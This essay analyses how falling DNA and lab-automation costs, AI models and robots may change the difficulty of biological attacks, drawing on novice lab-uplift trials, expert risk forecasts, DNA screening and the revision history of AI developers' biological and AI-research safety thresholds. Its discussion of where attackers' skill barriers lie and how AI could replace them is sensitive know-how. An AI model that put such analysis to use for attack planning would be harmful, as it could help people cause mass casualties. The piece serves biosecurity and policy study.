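Researchers still disagree about whether Wright's law or the time trend is the better method. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) call these the two best statistical methods discovered so far for forecasting average global costs, and say the best method "remains an open question". Wright's law has become standard in this kind of research, but they acknowledge "strong dissenters" who favour the time trend.

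Lafond and colleagues cite two dissenters, Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies with little accumulated production. In a later study, Magee and others found that costs had fallen exponentially even in fields where experience, which they measured by yearly patents, hadn't grown exponentially. If experience were the main cause, the decline in costs should have followed its uneven growth.

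The abrupt fall in sequencing costs in 2008 fits the dissenters' argument fairly well. It came when centres replaced Sanger machines with machines that worked differently, so years of practice with Sanger machines can't fully explain it. The new machines could still have become cheaper through experience once companies began making and using them.

The Second World War provided an unusual chance to separate the two explanations, because demand for weapons came mostly from the war, not from falling prices, and production didn't rise in step with time as it usually does. Using a large collection of data on military production, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* that growing experience and technological progress unrelated to it both lowered costs, by roughly similar amounts. On this evidence, using only one of the two formulas to predict the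 effect of a sudden rise in demand would probably give the wrong answer, because Wright's law attributes too much of the past decline to experience and the time trend attributes none of it.

Solar power may soon provide another test. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast a median cost for solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour using a time trend, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. They also model the parts of each technology separately, because these can follow different trends.

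### Which conditions the biological records meet

Nagy and colleagues accepted a record only if its unit kept the same function throughout, and only if it had at least ten years of costs and production with no gaps. A forecaster should also want a record without a sudden change of method, because the average rate before such a change may be a poor guide to the rate after it. The price records for biology compare with these conditions as follows:

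| Record | At least ten years | Steady unit | Known cumulative production | No sudden change of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Yes, 2001–2022 | Partly | No | No |
| Short synthetic strands | Yes, but only for years Carlson could cover | Mostly | Rough estimates | Partly |
| Assembled genes | Yes, but only for years Carlson could cover | No | Rough estimates | No |
| Laboratory automation | No record | No | No | – |

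The DNA records meet the length condition better than the other conditions, but they are out of date. The sequencing series stops in 2022 and Carlson's synthesis prices stop in 2017. In the error formula, $\tau$ counts from the last data point, not from today, so a forecast for 2031 would look nine years ahead for sequencing and fourteen for synthesis. It would therefore start with a good deal of accumulated error.

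A forecast of sequencing costs depends on which unit is used. NHGRI publishes one series for raw sequence and another for a whole genome, and Carlson suspected in a post on synthesis.cc (2014) that the differences between them would be too subtle for most viewers. The genome series fell less because it allows for the extra coverage that newer machines need. Farmer and Lafond used the genome series, and the raw series would have given them a faster trend.

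The change of machines is a bigger obstacle, because sequencing costs fell at very different rates before late 2007, in the four years that followed, and after early 2012. Extending the earliest rate would have produced far too high a forecast for 2012, and extending the 2007–2012 rate would have produced far too low a forecast for every later year. Farmer and Lafond argue that breaks of this kind happen but aren't "so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". That may well be true across their 53 technologies, but it could still be false for sequencing, which had the largest surprises.

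Carlson tried to fit learning curves to DNA in the middle of 2008. He described the exercise as "playing around" in *"Learning Curves" and Genomics* (2008), and about a week later he published a post on synthesis, *DNA Synthesis "Learning Curve"* (2008). New machines were changing the cost of sequencing at the time, so any rate he could have drawn from earlier sequencing data would soon have been obsolete.

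For synthesis, the main difficulty is that nobody knows how much DNA the industry has made. In *Guesstimating the Size of the Global Array Synthesis Market*, on synthesis.cc, Carlson estimated that companies sold about 24 billion bases of column-made DNA in 2014, assuming an average price of about $0.01 per base. He noted that customers might pay $0.05 to $0.10, depending on what they ordered. If they all did, the same revenue would correspond to only 2.4 to 4.8 billion bases. An unknown share of genes also came from DNA made on arrays, for which he found the market research unhelpful.

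Estimating production from revenue and price is imprecise and, worse, can make prices appear to follow Wright's law even if experience had no effect on them. Suppose an industry's revenue stays flat, as Carlson says it roughly did for synthetic DNA over a decade, while its price falls steadily. Dividing revenue by price then gives a production figure that rises exactly as fast as the price falls. Fitting Wright's law to these numbers would give an $\omega$ of about −1 and a learning rate of about 50%, whatever caused the price to fall, so a close fit would not be evidence that experience lowered it.

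It's also unclear which production should count as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this problem for machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The two main types use different materials and manufacturing processes, so making more of one may do little to lower the cost of the other. The paper's forecasts varied widely across plausible assumptions about how much learning the two types share.

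The same question arises for DNA synthesis, since manufacturers make short strands both on columns and on arrays. If experience with columns carries over to arrays, array synthesis started with decades of experience, and doubling that total will take a long time. If it doesn't, the total for arrays started near zero and could double many times in a few years, with a correspondingly large fall in cost. Carlson's price series for short strands avoids part of this problem because it follows only column synthesis, but buyers of genes increasingly depend on arrays.

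Learning rates for young technologies are uncertain too, even when it is clear which experience counts. Atouife and Jenkins used 20% as their base case for part of the hydrogen equipment and tried 15% and 25% as alternatives. After ten doublings of production, the cost falls to about 20% of its original level at a 15% learning rate and to about 6% at a 25% rate.

Of the two methods, only the time trend can be applied to the DNA records without inventing data, because it doesn't require production figures. In Farmer and Lafond's version, though, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last prices in the chosen period, because the prices in between cancel out. The forecast also starts from the last price. Carlson's record for assembled genes ends in 2017 at an unusually low price, which may have been below cost. Someone who used it as the last price would overestimate how fast prices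 were falling and start the forecast too low.

Lafond and colleagues warn of a similar bias wherever prices and costs change at different rates, for example when companies sell at a loss to win customers. The sequencing data are less prone to this bias because NHGRI recorded costs, though those costs depended partly on Illumina's prices.

Laboratory automation has no price record to extend. A forecaster could borrow a typical rate from other technologies, but average price declines in Farmer and Lafond's data ranged from about 1% a year for carbon black to 57% for sequencing. That range covers only technologies that had clearly become cheaper, and nobody has yet established that laboratory automation has.

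## How far cheaper inputs make attacks easier

Even a perfect forecast of DNA prices would be a fairly poor guide to how difficult attacks will be, because money is only one of an attacker's obstacles. The best evidence so far suggests that a lack of hands-on skill stops most novices, even when someone else pays for everything. Some researchers expect AI and automation to replace much of that skill, which could make attacks much easier even if DNA prices stayed the same.

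### The input's share of the total

Take an ordinary laboratory project that costs 100, of which 5 goes on one input. If the input becomes ten times cheaper, its cost falls from 5 to 0.5. That saves 4.5, and the project still costs 95.5. Another tenfold fall would save only 0.45. In general, if an input makes up a share $s$ of the original cost and its price falls by a factor of $f$, the new total is

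$$100 \times \left(1 - s + \frac{s}{f}\right).$$

| Input's share of the original cost | Total after a tenfold price fall | Total after a hundredfold fall | Total if the input is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5 | 95.05 | 95 |
| 50% | 55 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 19 | 10.9 | 10 |

*Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy* (Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan, 2009) treats a product's cost as the sum of the costs of its components, each with its own learning rate. In the simplest version of this model, one component gets cheaper with experience while the cost of the rest, such as labour or raw materials, stays constant. In one example, the improving component starts at 60% of the total cost and gets about 19% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles. After cumulative production has grown a thousandfold, that component costs about an eighth of what it did,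 but the whole product still costs 48% of its original price. Another thousandfold increase lowers that only to 41%, and it can never fall below 40%.

A forecaster could easily miss this floor. Over the first thousandfold increase in production, an ordinary experience curve fits the example about as well as published curves fit real products. A forecaster who assumed the next thousandfold increase would cut the cost by the same proportion would predict a cost of about 23% of the original, a little over half the true figure.

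*A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, reports that solar modules now make up a much smaller share of the cost of solar power than they did a few years earlier. Applying the modules' rate of cost decline to the whole system would therefore probably give a wrong forecast. Atouife and Jenkins studied hydrogen projects in which supporting equipment and construction account for most of the cost. They assume that these costs fall by 10% with each doubling of experience, compared with 20% for the core equipment. After ten doublings, the core equipment would cost about 11% of its original price and everything else about 35%.

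Components also affect one another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simulated a technology in which changing one component also changes the cost of those linked to it. The simulated designer tries random changes and keeps only those that lower the combined cost of the affected components. In the long run, the components that are hardest to improve come to make up most of the total cost and determine how quickly it falls. If a single component is the bottleneck, the total cost barely changes for long periods, then drops sharply when the designer improves that component.

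McNerney and colleagues modelled manufacturing costs, so their work offers only an analogy for attacks. If the analogy holds even roughly, further price falls in already cheap inputs will matter less and less. But a breakthrough in the slowest-improving component, which for a novice is probably skill, could suddenly make attacks much easier, and no one could foresee it from a record of DNA prices.

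The share calculation can also understate the effect of a price fall, because a cheaper product sometimes replaces labour. For example, a laboratory may stop joining gene fragments itself once finished genes become affordable. If a project costs 100 and switching to a ready-made input saves 20 worth of labour while the input still costs 5, the total falls to 80.

Cheaper inputs also make it easier to try again. If an attack has a one-off cost of 95 and each attempt uses 5 worth of the input, ten attempts cost 145. If the input's price falls tenfold, ten attempts cost 100, which is what a single attempt used to cost. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 40%. However, someone who fails for lack of skill may well fail for the same reason every time.

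### Novices in a real laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to showing what novices can do when money isn't an obstacle. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, paid for nothing, and could attempt each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core set of tasks.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. To measure the effect of AI, the researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

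The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Together they model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

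| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The difference on the core tasks wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

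The secondary results are more favourable to AI. Participants with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. After seeing the data, they combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, but there is little evidence that they helped people finish.

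Part of the reason is that the models made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as the other group. Participants who used the models more didn't do better in the cell culture task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it.

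Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem while preparing their pilot at Los Alamos. Volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 for the final study seemed to fix this, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Skill is a higher barrier for some laboratory tasks than for others. More than half of the participants without AI managed cell culture, which scientists usually learn from a mentor and which Hong and colleagues expected novices to find hard. Far fewer people than expected completed the other core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it across the core sequence. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of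 the odds of success.

The trial was probably easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks and kept them separate. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions, and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, particularly now that developers can connect models to specialised tools.

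Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to running more trials than finding money. Participants may also have been slow to learn how to use the models well, so the trial could understate how much the same models would help more practised users.

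Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI developer Reflection released in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. Those who used a pre-release version of Beam scored lower than those who used Kimi K3, a competing model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the trial compared two AI models, it can't show how much either helps compared with using no AI. Reflection says its laboratory trials, which it is running for more capable models, are at an early stage.

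### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Studies of written work find much larger effects than studies of laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

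An odds ratio can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group had done so, which is 2.7 times the share. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described the result as making success "almost five times more likely", which is true only if success is rare without AI. AISI scored the protocols against a checklist and had only some of them tested in a laboratory.

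Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices with access to AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. This is the most direct published challenge to Hong and colleagues' result, but it is difficult to weigh without a comparison group's success rate. More than half of Hong and colleagues' internet-only participants succeeded at cell culture, so success with AI doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

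The evidence suggests that AI has already made attacks much easier to plan, but its effect on the physical work remains uncertain. How much easier this makes an attack overall depends on how much of the difficulty was in the planning. A sound plan could greatly help a trained biologist working in an unfamiliar field, but it is little use to someone who can't carry it out. Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because these will be much harder to design and run than trials with novices.

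### Whether AI and robots could replace the skill

The input-share argument assumes that the other 95% of the burden stays roughly the same. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief gives reasons to doubt this. An AI system can lower the barriers without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use existing methods. Someone using specialised biological software currently has to choose the right program, prepare the data, write scripts and interpret the output. AI agents can increasingly help with all of these tasks.

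The brief suggests that agents may soon be able to coordinate several such tools to plan an experiment, analyse the results and try again. As automated laboratories become easier to use remotely, agents could reduce the expertise and the practical effort that advanced work requires at the same time.

Suppose that skilled labour accounts for 60 of the example project's total cost of 100, and that an agent with access to robots does the same work for 10. The total falls to 50, and the saving is ten times that from making the 5% input free. On this view, the price of laboratory automation matters most, and nobody has a long record of it.

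The Frontier Model Forum calls its brief preliminary and bases it largely on conversations with experts. It also concedes that agents could reduce the practical work of an attack without making the underlying science easier. The experimental evidence is stronger for computer work than for laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models already match or exceed human experts on benchmark tasks that combine biology and software. In the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA.

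That demonstration matters because it removes the need for a novice to assemble DNA by hand, which participants in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled to do. However, it covered only one procedure in a working laboratory, and a robot that can join DNA may be no use for keeping cells alive for weeks. It shows that software can replace skill in one step, but not how many other steps it could take over.

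Studies of AI-run research have mostly combined AI planning with human labour. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could make a standard laboratory procedure more efficient, and the model revised its proposals over several rounds of experiments. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI directs the experiments and people do the physical work, and predicts that automated laboratories might later let models learn from experiments directly. Even in OpenAI's experiment with Ginkgo's robots, experienced people had to handle the chemicals.

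Progress on one barrier can leave another in place, as it has in protein design. Designing a new protein that binds to a chosen target used to take months, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Specialised models shortened this to days or weeks of work by computational experts, and Claude can reduce the work further. Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks, so it now accounts for most of the time. If a project once needed twelve weeks of design and four of testing, instant design would cut the total from sixteen weeks to four, but any further saving would have to come from the laboratory.

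Working scientists also seem to use AI mostly away from the bench. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with twelve laboratory and field scientists, who used AI for tasks such as searching the literature, writing and making figures. One laboratory scientist said he "mainly only uses [AI] for data analysis". Twelve interviews can't establish how much AI could help with bench work, and experts who already have the manual skills have less reason to ask for help with them.

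It is therefore plausible that the barriers fall together, but this is unproven for physical work. The idea deserves more weight than it would get from Hong and colleagues' trial alone, because that trial used older models and no robots. Anyone using prices to judge how difficult an attack is would need to watch for skill becoming something people can buy.

### What forecasters expect

Surveys of experts try to combine all of these barriers into one number. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The full study appeared in 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.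 Its median expert gave these estimates:

| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts were right about how much this would raise the risk, the risk was already about five times their baseline, though they didn't know it.

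A later survey, conducted after o3 had matched the virologists but before Hong and colleagues' results came out, casts some doubt on that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys questioned different people and the questions weren't identical, but experts may have expected a test score to matter more than it did.

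Forecasters in the later survey disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage even if fewer than 100,000 people died. The median is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from deliberate attacks, and small changes in it mean little.

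Forecasters overestimated both the novices and the AI models. Their median prediction for the completion rate on the core tasks was 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The differences between these groups are uncertain because the groups were small. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

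Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a future trial found that AI helped more. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The estimate was 0.3% when 5% succeeded, so a tenfold increase in laboratory success raised the expected risk only about fourfold. Forecasters evidently think that laboratory skill matters a lot, but that there are other obstacles to causing an epidemic even after a successful experiment.

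GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk of bioterrorism with six parameters. These include the number of people with the resources and intent to attack, technical and operational success, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Input prices mainly affect how many people have the resources, and have little effect on intent or on how far a disease spreads once it is released.

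### Defences that prices don't show

The published price of DNA is what a legitimate customer pays. An attacker also has to get past any checks the seller makes on the customer and the order, and those checks can become stricter while the price falls.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected safeguards to undo most of the added risk from AI. That estimate assumes that governments and companies put into practice a legal requirement to screen customers and orders, along with measures to stop people from bypassing AI models' safeguards, so it doesn't show how much screening alone would achieve. Hong and colleagues' trial removed these obstacles by supplying the materials and turning off the models' safety classifiers.

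DNA screening is currently uneven. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that American rules have improved screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private DNA supplier. The Frontier Model Forum regards screening as an important safeguard outside AI companies' control, and says screening methods must keep adapting as AI-enabled design improves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues for several layers of defence, so that safety doesn't depend on any one working perfectly.

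Disease surveillance gives health authorities a better chance of containing an outbreak by detecting it early. An attacker would then need more skill or luck to cause a catastrophe, though surveillance does nothing to stop them from making a pathogen. The Belfer Center considers current detection too reactive because public health systems often identify a threat only after it has started to spread.

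Some price falls also help defenders. Sequencing has had the steepest price decline in the biological records, and health authorities can now test more samples for the same money. This may have made some attacks harder to carry out unnoticed, depending on how much surveillance governments pay for.

Defenses can easily improve while inputs get cheaper. If cheaper inputs increased the number of capable attempts by 10% but better screening stopped half of them, the number that got through would fall by 45%. An index of input prices would show only that attacks had become cheaper.

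## How long fixed thresholds have lasted

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first biological thresholds in 2023. Within two years, both had rewritten them and had models that might have crossed them. Each company added stronger safeguards without being sure they were needed. Anthropic has attributed its revisions mostly to progress in AI, unclear wording and competition, and never to the price of DNA or laboratory work. Governments have also had to revise fixed technical limits, some after five months and one after thirteen years.

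### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with an unusually full changelog that goes back to September 2023. In early November 2026, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* still described version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | In effect from | Replaced after | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
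| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 13 months | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 5½ months | No more tests fixed in advance; new threshold for AI research; weaker consequences for reaching the autonomy threshold | Its best tests changed often, fixed tests could miss risks, and the autonomy threshold was too strict |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 6 weeks | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
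| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 9 months | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level didn't warrant it |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 5 weeks | Complete rewrite; separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Ambiguous thresholds, slow government action, and safeguards too hard for one company to provide alone |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 4 weeks | Clearer AI research threshold | Readers found the wording unclear |
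| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 4 weeks | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | None given |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 6 weeks | New wording for the novel weapons threshold | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | – | AI research threshold revised again; new rules for Risk Reports | The threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" |

The eight policy versions that Anthropic has replaced lasted about four months on average, and five of them lasted about six weeks or less. The thresholds themselves lasted longer, because some revisions, such as versions 2.2 and 3.2, did not change them. The threshold for known weapons has also changed much less than the rest of the policy.

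No entry in the changelog mentions DNA synthesis, sequencing or laboratory automation. That is fairly good evidence that prices weren't a main reason for any revision, though some entries are too short to rule out a minor role. For example, the phrase "to better track the threat model of concern" could cover almost any change in what attackers can do.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, does include a relative cost. A model can meet it by fully replacing the company's researchers and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic could presumably write a similar threshold for biology, but it would be much harder to apply because nobody has a good estimate of what an attack costs, whereas the company knows what its own staff cost.

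### Why Anthropic kept rewriting it

Version 2.0 was largely a response to problems with testing. Under the original policy, Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin, meaning a model that passed would have to be scaled up about six times before it reached a threshold. Such a margin partly protects a developer against drift from any source, including cheaper laboratory work. But Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its methods didn't allow confident predictions of this kind. It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further progress would affect test results.

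Anthropic also changed how often it tested its models. Its first policy required full tests every three months, which the company found led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The company missed the deadline once, by three days. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.

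The same revision loosened a threshold that had been too strict from the start. Anthropic had planned stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate independently, partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had decided that the abilities it originally described didn't require those safeguards, so a model that reached them would only prompt further tests and faster preparation. Because this change corrected an early guess, it isn't evidence that the outside world had changed.

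In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. Because this promise tied reviews to the progress of Anthropic's own models, it wouldn't have required one even if the price of DNA synthesis had collapsed.

Version 3.0 was more about what happens after a model reaches a threshold. Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

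Williams and Freund describe another of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any history of threshold crossings can therefore be misleading, because the dates record when a company decided to announce a crossing, which may be some time after the model became capable enough.

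Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In this case, at least, the written policy was a poor guide to what the company would do.

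### The threshold that Anthropic rewrote most often

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how quickly a threshold can change when it is hard to define, even though laboratory prices play no part in it. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that level, but said that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the lower level and kept only the higher one, which is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

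The new wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers. A company whose researchers became twice as productive might still progress much less than twice as fast, because it would also need more computing power. Version 3.1 specified that Anthropic meant the speed of progress. If progress normally multiplies some measure of capability by 9 in a year, doubling its speed means multiplying the measure by $9^2 = 81$ that year.

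In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by the same amount, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that the threshold is supposed to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration.

After version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the threshold lasted four months. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, didn't meet the threshold.

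Outside observers would have put the date earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If so, the revised threshold was out of date within about a week. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its investigation, concluded from the published evidence that the company had already crossed the threshold.

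Disagreements about wording can therefore matter as much as changes in the world. Someone who saw a biological threshold rewritten several times in two years might easily attribute the revisions to cheaper laboratories when the cause was a problem with the definition.

### When models reached the biological thresholds

Developers have rarely announced that a model has definitely crossed a biological threshold. They have more often said that they couldn't rule it out.

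| Date | Developer and model | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Couldn't rule out the known weapons threshold; added safeguards as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Stronger safeguards in place; below the novel weapons threshold |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past the known weapons threshold |
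| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Past the known weapons threshold; below the one for novel weapons |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Still below the novel weapons threshold |

Anthropic introduced precautionary safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after its first policy. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and in June 2025 it described the steps it was taking as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The next month, about 19 months after publishing the framework, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, although it said in the system card, its safety report on the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

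OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability lasted about 32 months. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra.

The companies' similar timing in biology shouldn't count as two independent measurements. Their models had similar abilities in 2025, they worried about similar attackers, and each could see what the other was doing. Both had also revised their policies before these decisions, so the thresholds they applied in 2025 weren't exactly the ones they had published in 2023.

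Anthropic's later findings are more definite. A summary called *CB Threat Models* reports that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview likely to have crossed the known weapons threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This came sixteen months after the company first couldn't rule out that a model had this capability.

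Those sixteen months roughly show how wide the threshold is in practice. Anthropic avoided most of the problem by adding safeguards at the start of the period. A developer that waited for a definite finding would have spent more than a year releasing increasingly capable models without safeguards.

Price changes would probably have made little difference to a threshold that AI progress overtook in 20 months. At the average rates in Carlson's records, which end in 2017, the price of short DNA strands would fall by about 19% in that time and the price of assembled genes by about 49%. If an input accounted for 5% of a project's cost, those declines would lower the total by about 1% and 2.5%. A breakthrough in automation could have a much larger effect.

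### The novel weapons threshold

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a better candidate for slow drift because the company's models haven't reached it, but Anthropic has still changed it considerably. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) described a wider group of moderately resourced attackers, including teams with expert support, and damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, the policy referred to a team with millions of dollars and to consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

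A model can now meet the severity clause by enabling less damage. But the July wording also sets a demanding test by requiring the model to take the place of scarce, world-leading experts, so it isn't clear whether the threshold as a whole became easier or harder to meet. The shift from state programmes to smaller teams would make sense if advanced biology had become cheaper, but Anthropic didn't give that as a reason.

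These changes also make Anthropic's risk assessments harder to compare over time. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research, only six months after the first such report. A finding in August that a model was below the novel weapons threshold would not mean quite the same thing as it would have in February.

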